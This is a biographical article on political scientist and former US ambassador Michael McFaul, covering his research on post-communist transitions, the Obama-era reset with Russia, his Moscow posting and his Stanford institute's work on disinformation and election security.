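# Michael McFaul: political scientist, ambassador to Russia and director of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute

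## Education and the study of how communist regimes ended, 1981–2008

Michael McFaul, born in 1963, is an American political scientist at Stanford University who studies how dictatorships end and what replaces them. From 2009 to 2012 he was the senior official for Russia on President Barack Obama's National Security Council staff, where he helped shape the "reset" of relations with Moscow. He was US ambassador to Russia from 2012 to 2014 and directed Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies from 2015 to 2025. The institute's official biography, *Michael A. McFaul*, lists ten books by him. He began by studying the collapse of communism, and his later work extends to election interference, disinformation and artificial intelligence.

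### Montana, Oxford and Moscow

McFaul grew up in Montana and earned two degrees at Stanford in 1986, a BA in international relations and Slavic languages and an MA in Russian and East European studies. By then he had also studied at Leningrad State University (1983) and the Pushkin Institute in Moscow (1985), according to his curriculum vitae, *Vita* (2026). He went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship and completed a doctorate in international relations in 1991. His thesis examined US and Soviet intervention in the revolutionary movements of southern Africa as a step, in the words of its subtitle, "towards a theory of revolution in an international context". He has continued to return to the question of how much outsiders can affect another country's revolution.

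McFaul was a visiting scholar at Moscow State University in 1990–91, during the Soviet Union's last year. He consulted for the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democratic institutions abroad, from 1990 to 1996. In 1992 he was its Moscow field representative, promoting democracy in the country whose transition he was studying. He joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research organisation, in 1994 and spent a year in residence at its new Moscow centre. During that year he hosted and produced a news programme, *Lyudi* ("People"), on Russian television.

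Stanford hired McFaul as an assistant professor in 1995 and promoted him to associate professor in 2001. He had been a research fellow since 1991 at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research institution at Stanford, and became a senior fellow there in 2003. From 2005 to 2009 he directed the Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), an FSI centre that opened in October 2002 with money from the Hewlett Foundation. The centre did research and ran a summer programme for fellows from abroad, and CDDRL (2008) counted eight new books by its affiliates in two years. McFaul was also FSI's deputy director for most of that period, and its acting director in 2007–08, while advising Obama's presidential campaign.

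### Why some communist states became democracies

In *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, published in *World Politics*, McFaul (2002) asked why so few of the 28 states that had left communism were liberal democracies. The abstract puts the number at nine, but the opening paragraph names eight: the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovenia and, very recently, Croatia.

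The theory then in use was based on Southern Europe and Latin America, where many dictatorships gave way to democracy in the 1970s and 1980s as part of what political scientists call the "third wave" of democratisation. The standard account, by Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, divides the regime into hard-liners and soft-liners and its opponents into moderates and radicals. In this account, democracy is most likely when neither side can win by force. Soft-liners and moderates then make a pact in which they avoid contentious issues such as property, share the gains, and exclude the radicals and the masses. They don't have to believe in democracy to accept checks and balances, because neither side can defeat the other and both can tolerate the compromise.

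McFaul argued that when communist regimes ended, the stronger side wrote the new rules according to its own convictions. Democrats who were clearly stronger than the old regime set democratic rules, while old rulers who clearly had the upper hand built a new dictatorship. An even balance of power led to long confrontations and to unstable regimes between democracy and dictatorship. This was nearly the reverse of what was expected, since an even balance was supposed to be the best starting point for democracy.

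Such an argument goes in a circle unless the measure of power is separate from the outcome. McFaul therefore took the legislative elections of roughly 1989 to 1992. If the communist party or its direct successor won more than 60 percent of the vote, he coded the balance as favouring the old regime; if noncommunist forces did, as favouring the challengers; and anything else as even. For the outcome he adapted the 2000 ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries as free, partly free or not free. Some of the election results he cites show how far apart the starting points were:

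| Country | Result in 1990 | Who was ahead | Regime about ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Anticommunist movement Sajudis won 80% of seats | Challengers | Liberal democracy |
| Hungary | Renamed Communist Party won 8% of the party-list vote | Challengers | Liberal democracy |
| Moldova | Popular Front won about a third of seats | Neither side | Partial democracy |
| Belarus | Communist Party won 86% of seats | Old regime | Dictatorship |

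In McFaul's reading, Poland's apparently textbook pact of 1989 lasted only as long as the balance of power was unknown. When the government and the opposition movement Solidarity began round table talks that year, neither knew its own strength, because there had been no free election and no recent mass demonstration to show it. Nor could anyone be sure what Moscow would tolerate. The two sides compromised by reserving 35 percent of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house, for the communists and another 30 percent for their allies. Then Solidarity swept the seats that were open to competition, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that he would not intervene, and the deal collapsed. Poland never again held an election with reserved seats.

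A few democratic groups had formed in Uzbekistan by 1991, but they were no match for Islam Karimov, who had been first secretary of the republic's Communist Party and became its president. Karimov allowed one election, in December 1991, which he rigged and won with 86 percent of the vote. In Central Asia, change imposed from above led from one dictatorship to another, although scholars of earlier transitions had described it as a common route to democracy.

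In Russia, the case McFaul knew best, power was evenly balanced between the old regime and its challengers. Reformers in the Soviet government and moderates in the opposition tried twice to reach a pact. In the autumn of 1990 they failed to agree on the 500-Day Plan, a package of new economic and political rules. In the summer of 1991 they came close with the 9+1 Accord, which divided powers between the central state and nine republics, but hard-liners launched a coup in August before it could take effect. The coup's failure left Boris Yeltsin strong enough to ignore past agreements and dissolve the Soviet Union. Within two years Yeltsin and the opponents of his reforms had reached a new stalemate, which ended in violence in the autumn of 1993. Yeltsin won, dictated new rules and had voters ratify them. McFaul called the result a fragile electoral democracy and doubted that it could withstand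 the new president, Vladimir Putin.

In *The Missing Variable*, a working paper for CDDRL, McFaul (2006) explained why evenly matched opponents might fight rather than bargain. If both sides knew for certain who would win, the loser would give in without fighting. The winner is easy to predict when one side is much stronger, but hard to predict when the sides are evenly matched, so each may believe it can have everything. In Tajikistan, where rival clans and opposition groups were closely matched, the civil war killed fifty thousand people in the first year of independence and displaced another eight hundred thousand. Third-wave theorists, however, had expected the same uncertainty to make people cautious, and Moldova came near to a negotiated transition from a similar starting point. McFaul left it to later research to determine when a stalemate produces a pact and when it produces a war.

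Other countries fit the model badly. Armenia, Bosnia-Herzegovina and Georgia had strong anticommunist challengers but did not become full democracies, which McFaul attributed to border wars that brought nationalists to prominence. Romania and Bulgaria did better than the strength of their ex-communists would suggest, which he attributed to the attraction of the European Union and NATO. Both explanations are plausible, but he added them to account for cases the model did not explain. The coding also required some judgement. Tajikistan's 1990 election looked like a solid communist victory, but McFaul coded the country as evenly balanced because its ruling elite split soon afterwards. That is probably the right reading of Tajik politics, but it weakens the claim that the elections are an independent measure.

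### Competition because rulers were weak

Lucan Way (2005), in *Authoritarian State Building and the Sources of Regime Competitiveness*, compared Belarus, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine between 1992 and 2004. Way treated the four as autocracies that had not yet consolidated, where most scholars saw young democracies, and therefore asked why their rulers had failed to eliminate political competition. Way argued that incumbents could not hold their own elites together, control elections or use force against opponents, because they lacked experience, organisation or a state that obeyed them. In some places they also faced a national identity that opponents could turn against them. Way called the result "pluralism by default", meaning that competition survived without strong democrats, robust civil society or sound institutions to sustain it.

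The two accounts differ on Belarus. McFaul put its Popular Front at less than 8 percent of the seats in 1990 and attributed the later dictatorship to the democrats' weakness. Way put democrats at about a third of the seats that year in each of Belarus, Russia, Ukraine and Moldova. The gap may come from who counts as a democrat, since membership of the Popular Front is a narrower test than sympathy with reform. McFaul warned that a Communist Party card was not always a guide to a deputy's loyalties. If Way's count is right, the balance of seats in 1990 cannot explain why Belarus alone became a dictatorship so early.

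Way's account is stronger for these four countries. McFaul's middle category includes everything from Moldova's electoral democracy to Tajikistan's civil war, so it predicts little beyond instability. Way explains why competition lasts in one country and ends in another, arguing that it ends when the ruler learns how to suppress it or acquires the means to do so. This does little to weaken the other half of McFaul's theory, because Way limited the argument chiefly to countries under weak international pressure to democratise. That excludes Poland and the Baltic states, where organised democrats won and wrote the rules. Way later extended the idea beyond the region in the 2015 book *Pluralism by Default*, which traces much of the pluralism in the developing world to authoritarian weakness, according to *Lucan Way*, a CDDRL profile from Way's term as a visiting professor there.

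### Leaders' choices and deeper causes

"Inert, invisible structures do not make democracies or dictatorships," McFaul wrote in the 2002 article. "People do." He argued that wealth, culture and history shape what people want and how much power they have, but affect outcomes only through what people decide to do. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt had already objected that the balance of power in 1990 was itself part of what needed explaining. Geography and history might account for both the democrats' strength and the democracy that followed.

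McFaul replied that Poland had the same religion, nearly the same location and the same enemies a century earlier without becoming a democracy. He also pointed out that Russia and Belarus had different regimes by 2000 despite sharing much of their culture and history, while Belarus and Uzbekistan had similar regimes despite sharing almost none. Finally, he imagined Solidarity reaching a pact in 1981, when Leonid Brezhnev still ruled in Moscow. Poland, he argued, would then have ended up with far more guarantees for its outgoing rulers, perhaps for a long time.

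These examples show that culture alone does not fix a country's regime. They are weaker evidence against Kitschelt's argument, because something made Lithuania and Belarus vote in opposite directions in the same year, though they are neighbours and were both Soviet republics. McFaul accepted that future research would have to explain the balances of power themselves. He also suggested, on ideology, that the challengers called themselves democrats because communism's enemies abroad did.

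By 2006 McFaul had moved some way towards structural explanations. In a working paper, he identified the international system as the "missing variable". He argued that the Cold War rivalry between two superpowers had limited the kinds of transition possible in either camp, and that American predominance after 1989 allowed a wider range. He conceded even more about the long term, writing that "in the long run Lipset is always right", a reference to Seymour Martin Lipset, the sociologist who tied democracy to economic development. McFaul's preference for explanations based on human choice is best read as applying to periods of about a decade.

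### The case for promoting democracy, and Iraq

McFaul's belief that people make democracies gave him reason to think that outsiders could help them. In 2009 he published *Advancing Democracy Abroad: Why We Should and How We Can*, which argued for democracy promotion, meaning efforts by governments or private groups to help democratic institutions and movements in other countries. He had already argued for it in newspapers for years, largely on grounds of American security.

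In *Change the Policy in Iraq*, a September column, McFaul (2002) complained that both hawks and doves were arguing about Saddam Hussein's weapons. He argued that the aim should be a democratic Iraq, because Americans would worry no more about a consolidated democracy's weapons than about British or French ones. His main example was Russia, which still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Most Americans had nonetheless stopped fearing a nuclear attack, and he credited the change of regime in Moscow rather than arms control. The example has become less convincing with time, and his own article of the same year had already questioned whether Russian democracy would last. He added that many of the means of democratic change were nonmilitary. He also called for consistency, urging the administration in *Bush's Unfinished Business* to finish democratic integration in Europe as it turned to the Muslim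 world.

The Iraq war gave critics their best argument against McFaul's ideas. *The Importance of Losing*, published by Common Dreams in September 2003, observed that creating a democracy had replaced finding weapons as the definition of victory. It ridiculed McFaul's proposal for a new cabinet department to create states, as if new regimes could be pulled out of a hat. McFaul had put democracy ahead of weapons before the invasion, so he had not changed his justification afterward. But he had supplied a reason for regime change that did not depend on finding weapons.

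A month before the invasion of Iraq, McFaul neither called for war nor opposed it outright. In *Reshaping the Middle East*, McFaul (2003) wrote that antiwar marchers were wrong to think inaction would make anyone safer, but right to ask whether war would bring security or freedom. "A war to disarm Hussein alone is not legitimate," he wrote. If the United States had to fight, he argued, it should do so with allies, agree on the outlines of a constitution with Iraqi groups beforehand, put an international coalition in charge of Iraq for an interim period and renounce any claim on the oil.

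McFaul was also more pessimistic than most advocates of regime change. Even if President George W. Bush did everything on the list, he expected political freedom in the region to decline in the short run as frightened autocrats tightened control. He compared the project to Napoleon's attempt to bring democracy to Europe by force, and he expected rebuilding to take decades. The worst outcome he could imagine was a quick victory followed by attacks on American troops and calls to leave early.

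The Iraq objection does not refute what McFaul wrote, but it shows how demanding his conditions were. He also offered no clear rule for what to do if the government went to war without meeting them. His theory of transitions gave further reason for doubt. In Poland and Lithuania, democracy came from organised democrats who had beaten the old regime themselves, whereas he described the claimants to power in Iraq as weak and in need of American help. The 2002 article mentions Germany, Austria and Japan as democracies imposed by outsiders, but it barely explains how that worked.

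### The Program on Liberation Technology

CDDRL also housed an early Stanford attempt to connect the study of democracy with the internet. According to CDDRL's *Program on Liberation Technology*, the aim was to understand how information technology could improve governance, defend human rights, empower the poor and promote development.

Yosem, in *Program on Liberation Technology at Stanford University*, a message to a scholarly mailing list, named the program's founders as the political scientists Joshua Cohen and Larry Diamond and the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The same three were its principal investigators. Civic Tech Guide's *Liberation Tech* dates the founding to 2009, but the work had begun a little earlier, while McFaul still headed CDDRL. Cohen spoke at the centre's *Liberation Technology Workshop* (2008) on 4 December of that year. McFaul's only known connection with the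 program is that he headed the centre that hosted it. The Freeman Spogli Institute's 2009 annual report lists Diamond as CDDRL's director; McFaul had left for the White House.

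## The White House and the Moscow embassy, 2009–2014

McFaul was a peripheral adviser to Obama's campaign until Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008. According to *The Undiplomat* (Ioffe, 2012), he then persuaded Obama that repairing relations with Moscow would set the new administration apart from George W. Bush's. In 2009 he became special assistant to the president and senior director for Russia and Eurasia at the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign policy among the departments. His job was to prepare the president's decisions on the region and follow them through the bureaucracy. For three years he listened in on every phone call between Obama and Russia's leaders and attended almost every meeting.

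### The logic of the reset

Obama used the word "reset" in a television interview in December 2008, working from talking points that McFaul had helped to write. McFaul explained the reasoning in an interview for the Monterey Initiative in Russian Studies' *The Ambassadorial Series* (2021). The administration doubted that Russia was becoming more democratic or wanted to join the liberal international order, so it looked for specific agreements that would benefit both countries. It did not treat good relations as a goal in themselves, would not sacrifice Georgia or Ukraine to get Russian cooperation, and would go on criticising human rights abuses. McFaul's model was George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, who had favoured talking to Moscow about nuclear weapons even in the Brezhnev years.

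In an early dispute over an air base in Kyrgyzstan, Obama appealed to Russia's own interests. In 2009 the Kyrgyz president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, secured a pledge of $2 billion from Moscow and soon announced that he would close Manas, the base through which American troops flew to Afghanistan. Obama met President Dmitry Medvedev in London that April. As McFaul recounted in *Moscow's Choice* (2014), Obama acknowledged that the Kremlin was playing balance-of-power politics, then asked whether closing the base served Russia. He argued that the soldiers passing through were going to fight terrorists whom both countries considered enemies. Within months the Kyrgyz government extended American rights to the base, with the Kremlin's tacit support. McFaul credited Obama's argument, but money probably mattered too, since McFaul later told students in Moscow that Washington had bribed the Kyrgyz as well.

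The administration called the other half of the policy "dual-track engagement", meaning that American officials would deal with the Kremlin and with Russian society in parallel. When Obama visited Moscow in July 2009, he spent the first day in talks with Medvedev. On the second he had breakfast with Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, and spent the rest of the day with students, business leaders, civil society groups and opposition politicians, including Boris Nemtsov and Garry Kasparov. The White House's *U.S.-Russia Relations* (2010), a fact sheet on the reset, also reports an increase in American aid for Russian programmes on human rights, media and "political processes". This gave the Kremlin some basis for its later suspicions, though funding such programmes is far from organising a revolution.

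### What the reset produced

Obama and Medvedev signed the New START treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, with on-site inspections to check compliance. McFaul has described this as a 30 percent cut in the world's nuclear weapons, which overstates the treaty's reach. It lowered the ceiling on deployed strategic warheads by about a third but did not limit short-range weapons or warheads in storage.

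Russia also opened its territory and airspace to supplies for the war in Afghanistan. McFaul recalled that about 95 percent of supplies had previously gone through Pakistan. By June 2010, 30 percent travelled by a northern supply network, and 65 percent of that cargo crossed Russia. More than 35,000 American personnel had also flown to Afghanistan over Russia since July 2009. McFaul argued that the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan would have been much harder without an alternative to Pakistani roads.

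On Iran, Russia voted for Security Council Resolution 1929, which it could have vetoed. The resolution expanded an arms embargo and tightened restrictions on finance and shipping connected with the nuclear programme. The Council adopted it on 9 June 2010 by 12 votes to 2, with one abstention, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010). Brazil and Turkey voted against it. Russia also confirmed that it would not deliver S-300 air-defence missiles to Tehran.

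Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization took longest. McFaul pressed Georgia, already a member, not to block it. Russia signed the accession protocol in December 2011. Putin was president again by the time Russia became the 156th member on 22 August 2012, the date announced in USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Kirk Welcomes Russia's Acceptance of WTO Terms* (2012).

McFaul answers critics who call the reset naive by arguing that without it there would have been no New START, no northern supply route and no new sanctions on Iran. This is persuasive on arms control, because the old START treaty expired in December 2009 and someone had to negotiate its successor. But he is comparing the reset with a complete refusal to talk. It would be harder to show that the reset was better than negotiating over the same issues while demanding more on Georgia, where Russia still occupied Abkhazia and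 South Ossetia.

### Putin's return

McFaul had planned to return to Stanford in 2011, but Obama offered him the Moscow embassy to keep him in the administration. Cooperation between the United States and Russia was then at its height. That March, Medvedev astonished McFaul by agreeing to abstain on a Security Council resolution authorising force against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. In September, Putin announced that he would run for president again.

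McFaul told the Monterey Initiative in Russian Studies that he informed Obama at the time that "that chapter is over". In 2014, however, he had written that he and many others assumed the exchange of jobs would bring only minor changes in foreign policy, because Putin had been the paramount decision-maker all along. The 2014 account is probably the better guide to what he thought in 2011.

The parliamentary elections of 4 December 2011 did more damage. In McFaul's view the fraud was no worse than usual, but Russians with smartphones recorded it and spread the evidence on Twitter, Facebook and the Russian network VKontakte. The protests that followed were the largest since the last months of the Soviet Union. Putin accused Secretary of State Hillary Clinton of setting them off. McFaul arrived in Moscow in mid-January 2012, seven weeks before the presidential election.

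McFaul was the first person from outside the career diplomatic service whom a president chose as ambassador to Russia after the Soviet collapse. Many accounts call him the first non-career ambassador to Russia, but Robert Strauss, a lawyer and former US trade representative, held the post before him. The State Department's *Robert Schwarz Strauss* lists Strauss as a non-career appointee who presented credentials on 24 August 1991. He went to Moscow as ambassador to the Soviet Union, then served as ambassador to the Russian Federation until November 1992, according to Kansas State University's *Robert Strauss*.

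### The embassy meeting of 17 January

On Monday 16 January McFaul met senior Russian officials. On Tuesday he and the visiting deputy secretary of state, William Burns, met opposition politicians and activists at the embassy. The guests included the environmental campaigner Yevgenia Chirikova and Yelena Panfilova, head of Transparency International in Russia. Others were members of parliament from the Communists and A Just Russia, a centre-left party. Earle reported in *Opposition Leaders Brief McFaul* (2012) that members of a pro-Kremlin youth group filmed the guests as they left.

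That night Mikhail Leontyev, a commentator on the state-owned Channel One, told viewers that McFaul was no specialist on Russia but a specialist on "democracy promotion, pure and simple". He connected McFaul with American intelligence and with Alexei Navalny, the anti-corruption blogger, who had been on a fellowship at Yale in 2010. He also presented Strauss's appointment as part of a plan to help the Soviet Union collapse. *New U.S. Ambassador To Russia Gets Frosty Reception* (Balmforth, 2012) reports that the broadcast lasted nearly five minutes and aired hours after the meeting. McFaul has since recalled a 25-minute attack on the eve of his first day in the office. He may be thinking of another programme, but the contemporary report is the safer source for this one.

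A state television presenter asked whether McFaul had come "to finish the revolution", a play on the title of his 2001 book, *Russia's Unfinished Revolution*, according to The Independent's *A frosty reception for new US ambassador to Russia*. A week later Andrei Isaev, a deputy from Putin's United Russia party, demanded an ethics inquiry into the members of parliament who had attended. McFaul told the newspaper *Kommersant* that the charge was nonsense. He told Ioffe that most of his work had found outsiders' influence on political change to be "incredibly marginal", and almost negligible in big countries. Readers of his *Advancing Democracy Abroad* might expect him to hold a less modest view of outside help.

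A senior Putin adviser whom McFaul had long known told him not to take any of it personally. The adviser said that the campaign needed an anti-American argument and that it would all fade after the election. McFaul believed this at first, but by the time he left Moscow he had concluded that Putin sincerely thought Washington was trying to overthrow him.

### An ambassador on Twitter

Clinton told McFaul to engage with the Russian people as well as their government, and had an aide, Alec Ross, teach him to use Twitter, which he had never used before. He wrote in Russian and English on Twitter and Facebook and kept a blog on LiveJournal, a platform popular in Russia. Stanford Magazine's *A Chill in the Air* (2014) reports that he sent more than 10,000 messages and gained more than 61,000 followers in 25 months. The monitoring company Medialogia ranked him the tenth-most-quoted blogger on the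 Russian internet in 2012, according to Global Voices' *America's Digital Diplomacy in Russia After Michael McFaul* (2015).

He used these accounts to talk to schoolchildren in Vladivostok and to answer false reports within hours. In February 2012 the state-funded channel Russia Today claimed that he had sent Navalny to Yale. McFaul called the claim a lie in a tweet to the channel's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan (Earle, *McFaul Epitomizes Embrace of Social Media*, 2012). He later said that the phrase "untrue statements" would not fit into 140 characters. Some of his online attackers falsely called him a paedophile.

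Someone also impersonated McFaul on Twitter. In January the impostor opened an account whose name looked identical to McFaul's but ended in a capital "i" instead of a lower-case "l", and introduced it as his unofficial Russian-language feed. On the morning of the presidential election, 4 March, the impostor wished Russia fair elections. At 3:08 in the afternoon the account posted that observers were reporting many violations, which put the legitimacy of the vote in question. Arkady Dvorkovich, an aide to Medvedev, reacted angrily, according to AP's *Fake US Envoy's Tweets Spark Ire In Russia* (2012). According to Global Voices' *Russia* (2012), Simonyan wrote that the Americans had not even waited for the results, and the real McFaul disowned the account at 5:33 and pointed readers to the "verified" mark on his own.

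Neither report identifies the impostor. A presidential aide was among those fooled, so the Kremlin may not have been behind the trick. It worked because officials already expected such a message from McFaul.

The best-documented clash took place in Moscow in late March, when McFaul went to see Lev Ponomarev, a human rights activist and old friend, and found a crew from the pro-Kremlin channel NTV waiting at the door. NTV crews had also turned up at earlier appointments he had not announced. McFaul argued with the reporter in Russian, saying that if meeting Ponomarev meant supporting the opposition, then meeting the president the day before meant supporting the president too. He then lost his temper and called Russia a *dikaya strana*, a wild or uncivilised country. State media broadcast the insult across Russia, and McFaul apologised, explaining that he had meant NTV's behaviour.

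He also asked on Twitter whether NTV had a right to read his email and listen to his phone. *U.S. State Department Defends McFaul's Twitter Use* (The Moscow Times, 2012) reports that the State Department defended him. The department also complained to the Russian Foreign Ministry. NTV denied hacking and credited a "broad network of informants", which does not explain who the informants were or how they knew his schedule.

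Social media let McFaul reach Russians without going through television, though the audience was limited. Alexei Venediktov, editor of the radio station Echo of Moscow, told Stanford Magazine that the outreach worked with educated city-dwellers. He thought it harmed McFaul's access to the government, because Putin regarded social media as a tool of manipulation. McFaul regrets some of his tweets but still thinks the effort was worthwhile, because other media picked up what he wrote and Russians could hear about American policy from an American.

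### Did McFaul provoke his hosts?

The National Interest's *McFaul's Costly Mistake in Russia* argued that the embassy meeting served nobody's interest. A Moscow Times column, *How Hillary Clinton Got Back at Putin*, called it provocative for McFaul to see the opposition on his second working day, in the middle of a presidential campaign. In the Carnegie Endowment's *The McFaul Experience* (2014), Dmitri Trenin, then director of the Carnegie Moscow Center, attributed the trouble partly to coincidence. He noted that McFaul was accompanying Burns, who was following what had become standard practice for American visitors. Burns, a career diplomat, drew little comment, but McFaul had written about revolutions and "got the full brunt of it". Trenin nonetheless judged that the ambassadorship never fully recovered from this start. It also suffered, he wrote, because McFaul saw himself as an envoy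 to Russian society as well as to the state, which his hosts disliked, and because domestic politics had begun to weigh more heavily on relations between the two countries.

Trenin's account of the meeting fits the dates better. The embassy had arranged it well before McFaul arrived, and Putin had blamed Clinton for the protests the month before. Postponing it might have denied state television its pictures, but would hardly have removed the motive for the campaign.

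The complaint about McFaul's manner is stronger. Career diplomats were appalled that an ambassador would argue in the street with a hostile television crew. In May 2012 he told students at a Moscow university that Russia had "bribed" Kyrgyzstan to expel the Americans from Manas, and the Foreign Ministry rebuked him on Twitter. The $2 billion pledge gave him some basis for the remark, but he conceded that he should have been more diplomatic. These mistakes were avoidable, but they don't explain the law of July 2012 that restricted Russian organisations as "foreign agents", or the expulsion of the US aid agency later that year.

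In *Dosvedanie to All That*, an exit interview with Ioffe (2014) at the Sochi Olympics, McFaul defended the policy and denied that Washington had to choose between the Kremlin and Russian society. He cited the 2013 G20 summit in St Petersburg, where Obama discussed removing Syria's chemical weapons with Putin and a few hours later met civil society activists, including two campaigners for gay rights. He admitted failures too, and said the most painful was Russia's ban on adoptions by Americans. The embassy got more than seventy children out, but many others had to stay. The summit shows that Washington could engage with both the Kremlin and civil society, but not that this engagement protected any activists, and Russian civil society had much less room to operate in 2014 than in 2009.

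### NATO or democracy

In February 2014 protesters in Kyiv brought down President Viktor Yanukovych, and Russia annexed Crimea the next month. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago is a leading figure in the realist school, which explains foreign policy by states' power and security. In *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* (2014), he blamed the crisis mainly on NATO's enlargement. He saw the European Union's expansion and Western support for Ukrainian democrats as further ways of pulling Ukraine away from Moscow.

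McFaul replied that a constant cannot explain a change in behaviour. NATO began expanding eastward in 1999, yet Russia kept its troops out of Ukraine until 2014 and cooperated with Washington during the reset. He attributed the change to politics inside Russia, where Putin faced mass protest for the first time and needed an enemy. He also said he could not remember NATO expansion ever coming up in five years of meetings and calls with Russia's leaders.

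McFaul's account is useful evidence about 2009–2014, though he was a participant with a policy to defend. Mearsheimer has since said that McFaul told him about assuring Putin that NATO expansion was no threat, which is hard to reconcile with the subject never having come up. A realist explanation also doesn't depend on Russian hostility being constant. NATO had declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day join, and that promise could have worried Moscow less under Yanukovych and alarmed it again when he fell.

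The reset is also weaker evidence for McFaul's argument about leaders' ideas than he suggested. If Putin was in charge throughout, he approved both the cooperation and the confrontation, so Medvedev's more liberal outlook cannot explain the whole difference. The protests are a better explanation, and they support McFaul's argument about fear of democracy more than the one about leaders' ideas.

In *What Putin Fears Most*, published as Russia began its full-scale invasion, Person and McFaul (2022) argued that a flourishing democracy in Ukraine was the real threat to Putin. Their evidence is that the Kremlin's complaints about NATO rise sharply after democratic breakthroughs in former Soviet countries. Researchers could test this by counting the complaints each month and comparing their timing with that of NATO's decisions and the breakthroughs. It would be hard to separate the effects of the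 decisions from those of the breakthroughs, because they often come close together. In 2004, for example, NATO admitted seven countries in the spring, and Ukraine's Orange Revolution began that autumn.

Countries where a move toward NATO or a democratic breakthrough happened without the other are more informative. Finland, long a stable democracy, joined NATO in 2023 and Russia did not attack it, which is hard to explain with a theory based on NATO alone. A theory based only on democracy also seems insufficient, because Russia did not invade Armenia after Armenians overthrew their government in 2018 while keeping their alliance with Moscow. Records of what Putin told his advisers before the decisions of 2014 and 2022 would be better evidence than either comparison.

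In *What Putin Fights For*, Doris and Graham argue that Putin and the Russian elite saw democracy and NATO as parts of a single Western effort to contain Russia, so that dislike of one reinforced objections to the other. McFaul's account better explains 2012, when hostility rose without any new step towards Ukrainian NATO membership. Doris and Graham's is more plausible for Ukraine after Yanukovych, since a democratic government there was also likely to turn to the West for protection.

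### Departure, entry ban and the 2018 request

McFaul announced his resignation on 4 February 2014, citing his family's wish to return to California, and left on 26 February, after the Olympics. In a farewell interview with *Kommersant*, he said one of his greatest failures was not destroying the myth that the United States wanted a revolution in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Outgoing U.S. Ambassador Reflects on Job With Russian Media*. Later that year, Russia barred him from entering the country.

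In July 2018, at a summit in Helsinki, Putin asked President Donald Trump to let Russian investigators question some Americans. The next day Russian prosecutors named McFaul among those they wanted to interview about Bill Browder, an investor who had become one of Putin's best-known critics. The White House at first said that Trump found the idea interesting and would discuss it with his team. Shortly before a Senate vote on 19 July, it announced that he disagreed with the proposal. The Senate voted 98–0 for a non-binding resolution against handing over any current or former American diplomat or official for questioning. McFaul (2026) said in *My Interview with The Wire China* that he still worried that a third country might detain him and turn him over to Russia.

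## Directing the Freeman Spogli Institute and the turn to disinformation, 2015–2025

In January 2015 McFaul became director of the Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI), succeeding Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who left for the California Supreme Court. The director, a professor, oversees the institute's centres, helps raise their money and represents them to the university and governments, while the centres' own scholars lead the research. McFaul wanted to use his government experience to give FSI more influence on policy, and he planned closer cooperation with the Hoover Institution, according to the institute's *Former ambassador, political scientist McFaul to lead FSI*.

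### New programmes on technology and democracy

The Global Digital Policy Incubator began at CDDRL in 2017 as the successor to the Program on Liberation Technology. Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, ran it and Larry Diamond was its principal investigator, according to CDDRL's *Hub for global digital policy launches at Stanford*. They brought companies, officials and activists together to work out rules for the internet that would respect human rights. CDDRL's *Digital Technology and Democracy* (2017) lists McFaul as one of four hosts of the launch conference, and he later credited Donahoe with the Incubator's achievements.

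FSI opened the Cyber Policy Center in June 2019 under Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer. McFaul spoke at the launch as FSI's director. The centre's *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021) lists the Incubator among its four original programmes. The centre later became a joint initiative with Stanford Law School.

Another of the four was the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online platforms, including disinformation (false or misleading material spread on purpose). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, founded and directed it, and Renée DiResta managed its research. A $5 million gift from the foundation of Craig Newmark, founder of the classified-advertising site craigslist, paid for hiring, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time*. The staff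 grew from three to ten in two years and worked with 76 student assistants. Stamos, DiResta and their colleagues did the research, and in its review of those years the Stanford Internet Observatory (2021) thanked McFaul as head of the institute that housed it.

McFaul's own work on disinformation was about Russia. He had been smeared and impersonated in Moscow, and in March 2019 he testified to the House Intelligence Committee at a hearing on the Kremlin's use of oligarchs, money and intelligence in 2016. Three months later he published a much longer account.

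### *Securing American Elections*

Special Counsel Robert Mueller had investigated Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election, but his mandate did not extend to recommending policy, and Congress had not set up a commission like the one that examined the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Securing American Elections* (McFaul, Kass and colleagues, 2019) offered a partial substitute, with 45 recommendations in 108 pages. McFaul edited the report, wrote the preface and co-wrote two of its eight chapters, one on Putin's conduct in 2016 and one on disclosing campaigns' foreign contacts. Thirteen other people contributed. Within days of publication, Persily and Stamos took the recommendations to members of Congress and the Department of Homeland Security (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *Talking Election Security in the Nation's Capital*).

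McFaul and Bronte Kass started their chapter on the 2016 election from Putin's belief that Washington wanted to overthrow him, which McFaul had already seen in Moscow. They argued that Putin also believed he was defending conservative, sovereign values against liberal ones. In 2016 he wanted to discredit American democracy, partly because he still resented Hillary Clinton over Russia's 2011 elections. He also wanted Donald Trump to win, a preference he confirmed to a reporter in Helsinki in 2018. Trump had talked about lifting sanctions and recognising Crimea as Russian. The chapter gives much weight to ideology, as McFaul's work on Russia usually does, but the hope of sanctions relief would have been enough reason for Putin to prefer Trump.

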